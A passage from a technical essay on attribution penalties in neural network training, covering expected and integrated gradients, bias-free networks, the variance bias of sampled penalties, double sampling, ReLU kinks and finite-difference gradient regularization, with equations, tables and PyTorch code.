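        score = model(z).gather(1, y[:, None]).sum()
        (g,) = torch.autograd.grad(score, z, create_graph=True)
        total = total + (x - ref) * g
    return total / k
```

The training loop applies the penalty function Ω to the result, adds the task loss and calls `backward()` once. The batch size must be larger than k, or an example would become its own reference. The examples also need to be shuffled, because if the data loader sorted them by class, most references would come from the same class as the input.

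With k = 1 and 50 layers, a step takes 298 operations, compared with 199 for a penalty on the loss gradient at the training input, because the interpolated point needs its own forward pass. On the skin images, this extra pass barely increased the measured time.

### Whether one sample is enough

Erion and colleagues argue that k = 1 is enough because training averages over many steps. Ordinary training relies on the same averaging, since each batch gives only a rough estimate of the gradient of the full loss. With k = 1, every training example serves as a reference once per epoch, and the penalty adds one gradient call per step.

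Their own measurements show that a single sample gives a rough estimate. On a synthetic dataset of 1,000 examples, they compared attributions from a limited number of samples with those that used the whole dataset as references. The two agreed well only after 100 to 200 samples, so they used 200 to benchmark the method. They consider this consistent with using k = 1 in training, because training draws tens of thousands of references in an epoch.

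But these references are spread over tens of thousands of inputs, and each input gets one new sample per epoch. In the MNIST experiment, which ran for 60 epochs, each image got 60 samples, and the network changed between them. The averaging therefore has to work across examples, with the network learning from many similar inputs what it could not learn from one. This is plausible when the penalty pushes similar inputs in the same direction, but less plausible when it depends on details of a single attribution map.

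Erion and colleagues used k = 1 for the images, but they drew 10 references for gene expression data and used all 100 training patients as references for predicting survival from health records. In that last experiment, the whole training set fitted into one batch and training lasted 100 epochs, so there were only 100 updates to average over.

### Networks without biases

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, changed the network instead of the way integrated gradients are estimated. If a ReLU network has no biases, a single gradient evaluation is enough to compute its integrated gradients exactly, with zero as the reference.

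The proof is short. Multiply the input by a positive number α. A layer without a bias multiplies its output by the same number, because W(αa) = αWa and relu(αh) = α · relu(h). Max pooling and average pooling do so too. The factor therefore passes through the whole network:

f(αx) = α f(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ gives α · ∂f/∂xᵢ(αx) = α · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x). After dividing by α, the gradient at αx equals the gradient at x, so it is constant along the line from zero to x. The average gradient on that line is then just the gradient at x, and

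IGᵢ(x, 0) = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x)

The right-hand side, known as input times gradient, is an older attribution method that can differ greatly from integrated gradients in networks with biases. In the network with two inputs, both methods give attributions of 1 and −0.8 when b = 0. When b = −0.1, the gate is closed on the first half of the line from zero to the input, so integrated gradients gives 0.5 and −0.4, while input times gradient still gives 1 and −0.8.

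A network without biases cannot saturate along the line from zero, because its output on that line is proportional to α. The example 1 − relu(1 − x) needs both of its constants. Without biases, the attribution penalty takes the same compute as a penalty on an ordinary input gradient.

Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet, each with and without bias terms. The table shows each network's top-5 accuracy and the average difference between input times gradient and integrated gradients, relative to the size of integrated gradients.

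| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Difference from integrated gradients with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG-16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small differences that remain come from approximating the integral with a sum. Hesse and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal, which is fair for VGG-16, but ResNet-50's error rate rose by about a fifth, from 7.44% to 8.88%. They also used a ResNet-50 without normalization layers, because the usual ones subtract a mean and add a bias.

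Next they tested how well different attributions rank the pixels of an image. They blurred more and more pixels in the order that an attribution gave and recorded the logit of the correct class or the accuracy. These are the areas under the resulting curves for AlexNet without biases:

| Attribution | Gradients | Logit, most positive pixels kept (higher is better) | Logit, most negative pixels kept (lower is better) | Accuracy, most important pixels kept (higher is better) | Accuracy, most important pixels removed (lower is better) |
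|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 128 | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.79 | 11.68 |
| Input times gradient | 1 | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.83 | 11.68 |
| Single-sample expected gradients | 1 | 5.41 | 3.19 | 19.47 | 13.19 |
| Input gradient | 1 | 3.87 | 4.34 | 19.75 | 11.25 |
| Random order | 0 | 3.81 | 3.81 | 13.52 | 13.50 |

Single-sample expected gradients did clearly worse than input times gradient on all four measures. Hesse and colleagues point out that a single sample also fails most of the axioms, including completeness, which requires attributions to add up to the change in output. But the comparison tests each sample in isolation, while Erion and colleagues rely on averaging over many steps, so it is weak evidence about how the method performs in training.

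The training comparison used the health records from the NHANES I survey. Hesse and colleagues trained networks on 100 people to predict from 118 features whether a person would be alive ten years later, with a penalty that favours using few features. They repeated this for 200 random selections of people. The network without biases had a higher AUC than networks trained with the other single-gradient attributions, including single-sample expected gradients. Expected gradients needed about 32 references to match that AUC, and did slightly better with more.

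k = 1 was not enough here, as one might expect with only 100 updates. The figure of 32 is uncertain because Hesse and colleagues chose the penalty's weight λ from five values using one reference per example, then kept that value when they added references. A less noisy attribution may work best with a different λ, and fewer than 32 references might then be enough.

They then measured the price of 32 references by training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images, two at a time, on an A100:

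| Attribution in the penalty | Time per step | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients, 32 references | 1.12 s | 14.57 GB |
| Input times gradient, no biases | 0.0086 s | 4.21 GB |

The time differs by a factor of 130 but the operations by a factor of only about 32, so part of the gap probably comes from the code or how it runs on the processor. The number of references comes from a small network on tabular data, and nobody has shown that a ResNet-50 would need 32 references. Compared with expected gradients with k = 1, the saving would be about a third of the operations.

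### What the zero reference rules out

The main limitation comes from using zero as the reference. Input times gradient is small when the feature is close to zero, and it is exactly zero when the feature is zero, whatever the slope. In the network with two inputs, the unwanted feature x₂ is −0.4, so the penalty is (−0.8)² = 0.64 and its derivative with respect to w₂ is also 0.64. With a penalty on the slope, the derivative is 4. On an example with x₂ = 0, the new penalty would not act on w₂.

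The meaning of the zero reference depends on how the data were prepared. In the NHANES experiment, each feature had a mean of zero, so the penalty ignored any feature on which a person was exactly average. A user can choose another fixed reference r by feeding x − r to the network, but the logits are then all zero at r, so the network must give every class the same probability there. Expected gradients average over many references, which cannot be done with a single gradient.

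A feature can also matter without affecting the output on the line from zero to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function min(x₁, x₂) to show that reasonable attributions can disagree. For positive inputs, a network without biases can compute it as relu(x₁) − relu(x₁ − x₂). At (1, 3) the output is 1, and integrated gradients from zero attribute all of it to x₁. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics changes the features one at a time and averages over all orders, which gives each feature 0.5. If x₂ is the forbidden feature, the integrated-gradients penalty at this input is zero, although lowering x₂ below 1 would change the output.

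The method also restricts the architecture. It requires activations that scale with their input, such as ReLU and its leaky variants. Softplus, GELU and SiLU do not, so a user cannot combine exact single-gradient attributions with the smooth activations that restore boundary terms. The method also rules out standard transformers, because of their normalization layers and the softmax in their attention. Hesse and colleagues recommend first checking whether a model can work without biases.

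The scaling also helps with low-contrast images, because multiplying the prepared image by 0.3 multiplies every logit by 0.3 and leaves their order unchanged. In Hesse and colleagues' test, lower contrast sharply reduced the accuracy of the ordinary AlexNet but had no effect on the version without biases.

### Cheaper path integrals since 2025

Newer work also looks for ways to compute a path attribution from fewer gradients. In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) draw the references from the line between a starting reference and the input. They prove that averaging over these references is the same as computing a single integral in which the gradient at position α is weighted. For uniformly drawn references, the weight is α itself. A program can therefore use m evenly spaced points instead of random ones, which for smooth models makes the error shrink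 in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m.

Kamalov and colleagues also show that noise in the gradients adds only a third as much variance to the new attribution as to integrated gradients. But the weights shrink the attribution too. For a linear function, they halve the attribution but only reduce the standard deviation of the noise to 0.58 times its original size, so the noise is 15% larger relative to the attribution. The weights also favour points near the input, where a saturated feature has no gradient, so in the example at x = 2 the saturated feature gets an attribution of 0.25 instead of 1. They tested the method on three simple functions with artificial noise and did not use it in training.

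*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the network, as Hesse and colleagues do, but its method allows any reference and, in principle, biases. It uses graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules, and replaces ReLU with z + θz², where θ is a trainable number. Each such layer at most doubles the degree of the polynomial that the network computes, so with L of these layers the gradient along a straight line is a polynomial of degree at most 2ᴸ − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature integrates such a polynomial exactly from its values at 2ᴸ⁻¹ well-chosen points.

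With one layer, a single point in the middle of the line is enough. For example, the one-layer network used earlier to check double backpropagation, f = 3x², has a slope of 1.5 at the midpoint between 0 and x = 0.5. Multiplying that slope by 0.5 gives 0.75, the exact change in the output.

Feng and colleagues used four layers, which required eight integration points. The attributions added up to the change in output to within rounding error. On five datasets, the polynomial network's accuracy was between 0.9 percentage points lower and 0.7 higher than the standard network's, but it trained for more epochs on three of them and the same number on the other two. On molecules tested for mutagenicity, it took 800 epochs instead of 100. The number of integration points doubles with every added layer, so ten layers would need 512. Feng and colleagues used the method only to explain trained networks.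 In a training loss, eight points would still require eight double backpropagations per step.

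## What a penalty on sampled attributions constrains

Erion and colleagues justify using one random sample per attribution by arguing that the noise averages out over many training steps. This is true of the attribution itself, because expected gradients are defined as an average. But a penalty squares each attribution or takes its absolute value, and the average of the squares of noisy numbers is not the square of their average. For the saturated feature at x = 2, single samples average to the correct attribution of 1, but their squares average to 2.

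Ordinary training on small batches does not have this problem, because the task loss is an average over examples, so each batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. A penalty that was linear in the attributions would avoid the problem for the same reason, but it would be useless for most purposes, since training could lower it without limit by making the attributions more and more negative.

### The variance term

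Let A be one random sample of the attribution to a feature on a given input, with average a (the exact attribution) and variance σ². Let Aₖ be the average of k independent samples, which has variance σ²/k. The average square of any random number is the square of its average plus its variance, so

E[Aₖ²] = a² + σ²/k

Published work on attribution penalties does not seem to discuss the second term, although it follows directly from the definition of variance and is well known in other fields. In *Hutchinson Trace Estimation for High-Dimensional and High-Order Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023), Hu, Shi and colleagues trained networks to solve differential equations, using a loss equal to half the squared error in the equation. They estimated part of that error from random vectors and showed that the expected loss exceeds the exact loss by half the variance of the estimate.

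*Learning Neural Antiderivatives* (Rubab, Nsampi et al., 2025) explains the bias through the chain rule. The gradient of a squared estimate is 2Aₖ times the gradient of Aₖ. Both factors come from the same random draws, so they are correlated, and the average of their product differs from the product of their averages.

Longer training and larger batches average the penalty over more draws, so the average converges to a² + σ²/k. Only a larger k shrinks the variance term, σ²/k, and brings the average closer to a².

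For absolute values, the expected penalty is also at least as large as the exact one:

E|Aₖ| ≥ |a|

The expected absolute value of Aₖ equals |a| if all possible samples have the same sign. If a = 0 and k is large enough for Aₖ to be roughly normal, the expected absolute-value penalty is about 0.8σ/√k, which falls more slowly with k than the σ²/k that noise adds to a squared penalty. But the excess in the absolute-value penalty almost disappears once a is large relative to the noise. If a is twice the standard deviation of Aₖ, noise raises the average absolute value by less than 1% and the average square by 25%.

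Ore and Plehn (2026) faced the same choice in *Unfolding without Iterations, Adversaries, or Surrogates*, a particle physics paper in which the loss was the size of a parameter gradient estimated from a batch. The sum of absolute values worked better than the sum of squares, and they attributed this to its smaller bias.

How much noise remains also depends on where the penalty takes its averages. Erion and colleagues' gene penalty first averages each gene's absolute attributions over the examples, then squares the differences between related genes. A larger batch reduces the noise that goes into the squares, but not the noise inside the absolute values. Their image penalty uses absolute differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels. Both attributions are computed from the same reference and position on the line, so part of the noise cancels.

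### Attributions that cancel

The variance term can be the entire penalty. Suppose a model has one input, f(x) = sin(2πx), and we attribute its output at x = 1 relative to the reference 0. The output is 0 at both points, so by completeness the integrated-gradients attribution is 0. A single sample is the slope at a random point α between 0 and 1, which is 2π cos(2πα). Its average is 0, but its average square is 4π² × ½ = 2π².

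| Samples per attribution | Expected squared penalty | Expected absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.7 | 4.00 |
| 32 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Exact attribution | 0 | 0 |

The 4.00 is the output's total movement between 0 and 1, where it rises by 1, falls by 2 and rises by 1 again. In a model with one feature, the single-sample absolute penalty measures this total movement along the line, whereas the exact attribution measures only the net change.

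If training can adjust the height c of the wave f(x) = c · sin(2πx), the exact penalty is 0 for every c, so it never changes the model. The expected squared penalty with one sample is 19.7c², so gradient descent flattens the wave. With 32 samples, this effect is 32 times weaker.

In this example the noise comes entirely from the position on the line. With expected gradients it can also come from the reference. Take a linear model f = wx, and draw the references from data in which the feature has mean μ and variance s². The slope is w everywhere, so the position does not matter, and one sample is (x − x′)w. The expected squared penalty is then

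w² · ( (x − μ)² + s²/k )

An exact penalty has only the first term in the brackets. At x = μ it is zero for every w, so it does not constrain w there. With w = 2, s = 1 and k = 1, the sampled penalty at x = μ is 4, and so is its derivative with respect to w.

A feature's attribution can therefore be zero on an example because its value there is average. In Decoy MNIST, for example, the shade of a gray square reveals the digit. If a model's output were linear in the shade, the shade would get zero attribution on images where it is average, however strongly the model relied on it.

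The difference matters less when every example carries the penalty. Averaged over the whole dataset, the exact penalty on the linear model is w²s² and the single-sample penalty is 2w²s², so the noise only doubles the effective λ. When people have masked only a few examples, all near the mean, the exact penalty barely affects w, but the single-sample penalty still does.

### One sample as a gradient penalty between examples

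Written out for k = 1, the expected squared penalty on feature i is

E over x′ and α of [ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² · (∂f/∂xᵢ(z))² ],  z = x′ + α(x − x′)

The penalty on sampled attributions is an ordinary gradient penalty with two changes. It measures slopes at random points between pairs of training examples instead of at the examples, and it weights each feature's squared slope by the squared difference between the two examples in that feature. Slopes of opposite sign cannot cancel, because the penalty squares each slope before averaging.

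A similar penalty is common in generative adversarial networks, which Etmann lists among the uses of double backpropagation. In these models, one network generates images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. A widely used version of the penalty pushes the length of the second network's input gradient toward 1 at random points on the lines between real and generated images.

For a mask that marks a feature as irrelevant, the single-sample penalty is stricter than the exact one and probably closer to what the user wants. It reaches zero only if the model's slope on the feature is zero at practically every point on the lines where the feature varies, whereas the exact penalty also reaches zero when positive and negative slopes cancel out. Unlike a gradient penalty at the training inputs, the single-sample penalty also detects saturation, because some of its points fall on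 the part of the line where the output is still rising.

The extra strictness can restrict the model without improving its behaviour on real inputs, because it flattens the function at points the model may never receive in use. A point halfway between two photographs, for example, looks like a double exposure. The variance term also penalizes legitimate nonlinear use of a feature if the penalty covers all features rather than only unwanted ones.

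Sampling variance distorts training more obviously when the penalty pulls an attribution toward a target other than zero, as Liu and Avci did for toxic words. For a target t, the expected penalty is (a − t)² + σ²/k. Suppose a linear model should give an attribution of 1 to a feature that lies one standard deviation above its mean, with s = 1. The exact attribution is w, so the right weight is 1. With one sample, the expected penalty is (w − 1)² + w², which is lowest at w = 0.5. Training on this penalty alone would give half the intended attribution. With 32 samples, it would give 0.97.

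Noise can also distort comparisons between features. The sparsity penalty that Erion et al. and Hesse et al. used on health records compares the average absolute attributions of 118 features, some continuous and some yes-or-no. In a linear model, using one sample instead of the exact attribution raises this average by 41% for a normally distributed feature. It doesn't change the average for a yes-or-no feature, because two random people's answers differ, on average, by exactly as much as one random person's answer differs from the mean. A single-sample penalty would therefore overestimate the importance of the continuous features.

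This may be part of the reason why Hesse and colleagues needed about 32 references to match their own method. They took the improvement with more references as a sign that better attributions make better penalties. But changing the number of references changes both what the penalty constrains and the noise in each training step, and their experiment does not separate the two effects.

### Two independent samples

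For squared penalties the bias has a simple cure, which is to multiply two independent samples instead of squaring one. If A and B are independent samples of the same attribution, the average of their product is the product of their averages:

E[A · B] = a · a = a²

The method also works when the penalty has a target t. *Martingale-Consistent Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a short proof that the product of two independent errors, (A − t)(B − t), is an unbiased estimate of (a − t)². In the example with a target of 1, this restores the correct weight of 1.

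In reinforcement learning, this technique is called double sampling. It can be awkward there because it may require returning to the same state and sampling the outcome again. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) notes that this isn't a problem when one can simulate several complete runs. Double sampling is easy for attributions because a program can always draw a second reference and a second position for the same input.

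The second sample does not need double backpropagation. The gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so one sample can supply the number a and the other its gradient. *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (2016) uses two draws in this way to estimate the effects of prices and other treatments, and points out that the method applies to many losses that combine a norm with an integral. In PyTorch, let `eg_sample` return the single sample `(x - ref) * g` that the loop in `expected_gradients` computes for one shift, with `create_graph` as an extra argument. The attribution penalty is then:

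```python
A = eg_sample(model, x, y, shift=1, create_graph=True)
B = eg_sample(model, x, y, shift=2, create_graph=False)
penalty = 2 * (mask * A * B).flatten(1).sum(dim=1)
```

PyTorch treats B as a constant, so the penalty needs the factor 2 to give the right gradient, but this factor also makes the penalty's printed value average 2a² instead of a². The two calls must use different shifts, because with the same shift both samples would share a reference and the variance from the references would remain.

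For a network of 50 layers, a step takes 199 large linear operations for A, 100 for B and 99 for the task loss. The total of 398 compares with 298 for a single squared sample. With more than two samples, one can average the products of all pairs of different samples:

[ (A₁ + … + Aₖ)² − (A₁² + … + Aₖ²) ] / ( k(k − 1) )

Ore and Plehn use this form for another of their losses. The form needs no extra factor of 2 if all k samples keep their computation graphs.

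#### What the correction costs

The products are noisy and can be negative. In the sine example, the product of two samples correctly averages 0, with a standard deviation of 19.7. The square of the average of the same two samples has a smaller standard deviation, 11.0, but its mean is 9.9 instead of 0. With 32 samples, the corrected and uncorrected penalties are about equally noisy, so there is little reason to keep the bias.

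Ore and Plehn found that negative values made stable optimization difficult. They note that replacing these values with zero brings back some bias, and the amount depends on where the replacement is made. Replacing every negative product in the sine example with zero would give an average penalty of 8.0, hardly better than the 9.9 from squaring the average. It is safer to sum over all features and examples first and replace only a negative total, because positive and negative errors can then cancel.

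Experiments on differential equations suggest that correcting the bias is not always worth the added noise. Hu, Shi and colleagues preferred the biased loss because it is faster and its bias is small with enough random vectors. They also argued that a decaying learning rate makes the bias fade, but this argument is weak. A smaller learning rate shrinks the bias and the useful part of the gradient by the same factor, so it does not change where training converges.

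Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) found in *Bias-Variance Trade-off in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* that the biased version of the loss converged faster and the unbiased version was more accurate. They combined the two by training with the biased loss until it stopped falling and then switching to the unbiased one. The same schedule is possible with an attribution penalty, but there seem to be no published tests of double sampling on attributions.

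*Batch Stationary Distribution Estimation* (2020) avoids the second sample by rewriting the square as a maximum over an extra variable v:

a² = max over v of (2av − v²)

For a fixed v, the expression is linear in a, so a single sample gives an unbiased estimate. The best v is a itself, so v acts as a running estimate of the attribution. That paper needs only one v. A penalty on individual attributions would need one for every feature of every example, or 47 million for the MNIST training images. Each would get only one update per epoch while the network kept changing. The method is better suited to penalties on attributions averaged over the dataset, which need one v per feature.

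No such correction exists for absolute values. Suppose a sample is 1 with probability q and −1 otherwise, so its mean is a = 2q − 1. The expected value of any function of k samples is a polynomial in q, but |a| = |2q − 1| is not, because it has a corner at q = ½. An unbiased penalty therefore has to use squares rather than absolute values. With absolute values, taking more samples reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

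### Kinks on the path

Hu, Yang and colleagues prove that two independent samples give unbiased estimates of both the loss and its parameter gradient. The gradient result requires that the average of the derivatives equals the derivative of the average. This fails for attributions in a ReLU network, because the slope at a fixed point on the line jumps when a unit switches on or off. Two samples then give an unbiased estimate of the penalty but a biased estimate of its gradient.

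A single unit shows the error. Let f = relu(wx + b) with w = 1 and b = −0.5, and compare x = 1 with the reference 0. The unit is inactive on the first half of the line from 0 to 1 and active on the second half, so the attribution is 0.5. By completeness, the attribution equals f(1) − f(0), which is w + b for parameters close to these, so its derivatives with respect to w and b are both 1.

A sampled attribution is w if the random point lies beyond the kink and 0 if the point lies before it. Automatic differentiation treats the gate as a constant, so the derivative with respect to w is 1 for half of the samples and 0 for the other half, which averages to 0.5. The derivative with respect to b is always 0.

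The missing parts arise because the kink, at α = −b/w, moves when b or w changes. Raising b by 0.01 moves it from 0.50 to 0.49 and activates the unit on another hundredth of the line, where the slope changes from 0 to 1. This adds 0.01 to the attribution, which accounts for the whole derivative with respect to b. Raising w by 0.01 moves the kink about half as far, which accounts for the other 0.5. These are boundary terms like those of a penalty at a single input, except that the randomness comes from the position on the line instead of the data.

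| Penalty | Value | True derivatives (w, b) | Automatic differentiation (w, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact attribution, squared | 0.25 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0 |
| One sample, squared (average) | 0.5 | 1.5, 1 | 1, 0 |

Two independent samples also give, on average, the derivatives in the first row, so removing the variance term does not remove this error.

Gradient descent on the exact penalty would lower w and raise the threshold by lowering b. With automatic differentiation, it lowers only w, and does so more and more slowly. At w = 0.6 the attribution is 0.1 and the true derivative of its square with respect to w is 0.2, but automatic differentiation gives 0.033 because the unit is open on only a sixth of the line. Whether this error helps or hurts depends on the network. It helped with the saturated feature, where the missing term would have cancelled a useful signal.

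Taking more samples does not fix this, just as using larger batches does not fix it at a single input. More samples make the steps of the estimate smaller, but each step is still flat in b. *Bundled Gradients through Contact via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) proves a general version of this result for robot simulations, in which forces can jump when objects touch. If a function has jumps, the average of its sampled gradients almost surely fails to converge to the gradient of the averaged function.

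Sornwanee (2026), in *Differentiable Integer Programming is not Differentiable*, examined what happens when training follows such gradients anyway. In a one-variable problem, the flawed gradient was the exact gradient of a different loss, which happened to lead to a better answer than the intended loss did. Sornwanee suggests this may explain why the criticized method still performed well. With more variables, the flawed gradient may not be the gradient of any loss.

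The ReLU unit is such a case. Automatic differentiation of its attribution gives an average derivative of 1 + b/w with respect to w and 0 with respect to b. If a function's derivative in b is zero everywhere, its derivative in w cannot depend on b. Training on these gradients therefore does not minimize any fixed penalty, so it is worth checking whether the penalty falls during training.

### Restoring the missing derivative

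The boundary term of the single unit is easy to add by hand. The attribution is an integral of w from the kink to 1, so the Leibniz rule for differentiating an integral with a moving limit gives the missing term. *Unbiased Monte Carlo Greeks for Discontinuous Payoffs* uses this rule to correct the derivatives of financial contracts without bias or tuning. In a deep network, however, applying the rule would require finding every unit that switches along every sampled line.

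*Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches* (2023) estimates the two parts separately for programs with many branches. It averages the ordinary derivatives over random runs, then adds the effect of each branch, using an estimate of how often the branch condition comes close to its threshold. For a ReLU unit, the corresponding quantity is the density of h at zero along the line. Such an approach needs extra bookkeeping for every unit.

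Camera calibration offers two simpler ideas. *Real Cameras are Radiometric* differentiates an integral over a lens opening whose radius is itself a parameter. It places the sample points relative to the radius, so that they move with it and none crosses the edge. It also slightly blurs the sharp edges of the printed calibration pattern, which turns jumps into steep but smooth slopes. Using the first idea here would require sample points that move with the kinks, which again means knowing where the kinks are. The second idea carries over directly, by replacing ReLU with softplus.

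With softplus, the slope at a point is wσ, where σ is the sigmoid of β(wα + b), and its derivative with respect to b is wβσ(1 − σ). For the unit above, the average of this derivative over the line is tanh(β/4), which approaches 1 as β grows, as does the average derivative with respect to w. In this symmetric example, the attribution is exactly 0.5 for every β.

As with a penalty at a single input, a large β makes the restored derivative noisy. Its average square over the line is

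∫₀¹ ( wβσ(1 − σ) )² dα ≈ wβ/6

which is β/6 for w = 1. (Substituting σ for α turns the integral into wβ times the integral of σ(1 − σ) from almost 0 to almost 1, which is close to 1/6.) The noise thus grows without limit as softplus approaches ReLU:

| β | Average derivative for b | Average square | Standard deviation of one sample | Samples for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 9 |
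| 10 | 0.99 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 70 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 8.33 | 2.71 | 734 |
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | none suffice |

A single sample per step can still work, because the sampled derivative is correct on average and its noise cancels over many steps. The same argument for k = 1 fails for the squared attribution. At β = 50, however, most steps would give almost no signal for b and a few would give a very large one, so a β of about 10 is a better compromise for a unit of this scale.

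An unbiased gradient of the squared attribution a² requires both smoothing and double sampling, because they correct different errors. Softplus alone gives the correct gradient of a² + σ²/k, which includes a variance term. Using two independent samples with ReLU removes that term, but the gradient omits the effect of the kinks moving as the weights change. When a mask marks a feature the model should not use, penalizing the variance is also desirable, so one sample with a smooth activation is enough. Double sampling is worth the extra computation mainly when the attribution has to reach a particular value.

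## Replacing the second backward pass with finite differences or forward-mode derivatives

Double backpropagation computes exactly how an input gradient changes with the parameters. A finite difference estimates the same change by running the network at two nearby inputs and comparing the outputs, so training needs only ordinary forward and backward passes. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, used this method on ImageNet because they considered double backpropagation too slow for large networks. Their penalty is the squared length of the loss gradient, and a training step goes as follows:

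1. Run a forward and a backward pass to get the loss gradient g at the input x.
2. Divide g by its length to get a direction d, and treat d as a constant from here on.
3. Run a second forward pass at x + hd, where h is a small step.
4. Use ((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h)² as the penalty, where ℓ is the loss, and backpropagate once through both losses.

The loss rises at the rate g · d = ‖g‖ in the direction of its own gradient, so the penalty in step 4 approximates ‖g‖². Treating d as a constant introduces negligible error for small h, because changing the parameters only rotates d, and a slight rotation away from the steepest direction leaves the slope unchanged to first order.

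The same argument works for a mask that marks some features as irrelevant. The step then follows only the masked part of the gradient:

```python
x.requires_grad_(True)
losses = F.cross_entropy(model(x), y, reduction="none")
(g,) = torch.autograd.grad(losses.sum(), x, retain_graph=True)
d = F.normalize((mask * g).flatten(1), dim=1).view_as(x)
moved = F.cross_entropy(model(x.detach() + h * d), y, reduction="none")
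penalty = ((moved - losses) / h) ** 2
(losses + lam * penalty).mean().backward()
```

Using `retain_graph=True` in place of `create_graph=True` was a mistake in double backpropagation because it makes `g` a constant, but here `g` should be one.

Finite differences also extend to any differentiable penalty Ω on a single input gradient. If q is the derivative of Ω with respect to the input gradient, and s is the output that the gradient belongs to, then

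∂Ω/∂θ ≈ (‖q‖ / h) · [ ∂s/∂θ at x + hq/‖q‖ − ∂s/∂θ at x ]

Dividing by a small h magnifies any difference between the two forward passes that the step didn't cause. With h = 0.01, the difference is multiplied by 100 and its square by 10,000. Dropout must therefore switch off the same units in both passes, or none. Rounding can also erase most of the step. A step of length 0.01 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each by about 0.00018, but in the 16-bit format bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 0.0039 apart.

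### Speed and robustness

Finlay and Oberman found finite differences about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks for MNIST and about 50% faster on networks for CIFAR-10. This is probably because software runs ordinary passes with better-tuned routines, even though the code above takes more large linear operations than double backpropagation (248 versus 199 for 50 layers). Finite differences also work with operations for which PyTorch has no second derivative.

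The goal was to protect classifiers from adversarial attacks, which change an image slightly to cause an error. The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. In the CIFAR-10 results below, an attack could change each pixel by at most 2/255 or 8/255 of the brightness range. The penalized networks used h = 0.01 and a variant that penalizes the sum of the absolute slopes by stepping along the signs of the gradient.

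| Training | Error without attack | Error, attacks up to 2/255 | Error, attacks up to 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 70.8% | 98.9% | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.5% | 24.9% | 70.4% | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 9.0% | 18.5% | 58.7% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 53.9% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 16.3% | 22.9% | 46.0% | 12.1 |

The penalty gave much of the protection of adversarial training in less than half the training time. Finlay and Oberman put the gap between the two methods at about 5%, but against the larger attacks it was almost 13 percentage points. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 took 33 to 34 hours to train on four GPUs with the penalty, compared with 20 hours without it.

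They also argued that the finite-difference error is useful, because shrinking it makes the loss more nearly linear around each image. They estimated that the loss of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network could exceed its linear approximation by up to 1.80 within a distance of 0.5. With the penalty at λ = 1, this fell to 0.02. But the stronger adversarial training also reached 0.02, and none of their tables includes a network trained with double backpropagation, so the improvement may come from small gradients alone.

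### Steps that cross a kink

A finite difference measures the average slope between two inputs. In a ReLU network, that average differs from the slope at the first input if a unit switches on or off between the two. An example is the network f = relu(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), with w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 and b = 0. At the input (1, −0.4), its output is 0.2 and its slope with respect to x₂ is 2. With x₁ fixed at 1, the kink is at x₂ = −0.5.

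| Step in x₂ | Output after the step | Measured slope | Gradient of squared slope for b | Gradient of squared slope for w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 1 | 10 | −4 |
| −0.05 | 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| +0.2 | 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The steps of −0.05 and +0.2 stay on the same side of the kink and give the same result as double backpropagation. The step of −0.2 crosses the kink to a point where the output is 0 and stays 0 under small parameter changes, so the measured slope is f(x)/0.2 = 5(w₁ − 0.4w₂ + b). Its derivative is 5 with respect to b and −2 with respect to w₂, and squaring the slope doubles both.

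With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent on the −0.2 penalty lowers b from 0 to −1, which closes the gate, and raises w₂, the weight on the unwanted feature, from 2 to 2.4. Softplus had a similar effect at β = 5. The size and direction of the finite-difference step therefore determine whether the penalty can act on the gates.

These gradients are exact for the average slope. The output of a ReLU network does not jump at a kink, so differentiating the difference between two outputs loses no boundary term. To see the effect on a whole dataset, let x₁ vary as before, so that h is uniform between −1 and 1 and the true derivative of the average squared slope with respect to b is 2:

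| Step in x₂ | Inputs on which the unit switches | Average gradient for b on those inputs | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 20% | 10 | 2 |
| −0.05 | 5% | 40 | 2 |
| −0.01 | 1% | 200 | 2 |
| Double backpropagation | none | none | 0 |

A small step therefore behaves like a softplus with a large β. The gradient is right on average, but it comes entirely from a few inputs. A larger step spreads the gradient over more inputs but changes the penalty. The exact average squared slope is 2, compared with 1.97 for a step of −0.01 and 1.47 for a step of −0.2.

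Finlay and Oberman's method always steps in a direction that raises the loss. If the small network is a two-class model and the correct label is 1, moving in this direction lowers h and reaches the kink after a distance of 0.089. If the label is 0, the direction leads away from the kink, so no step size closes the gate.

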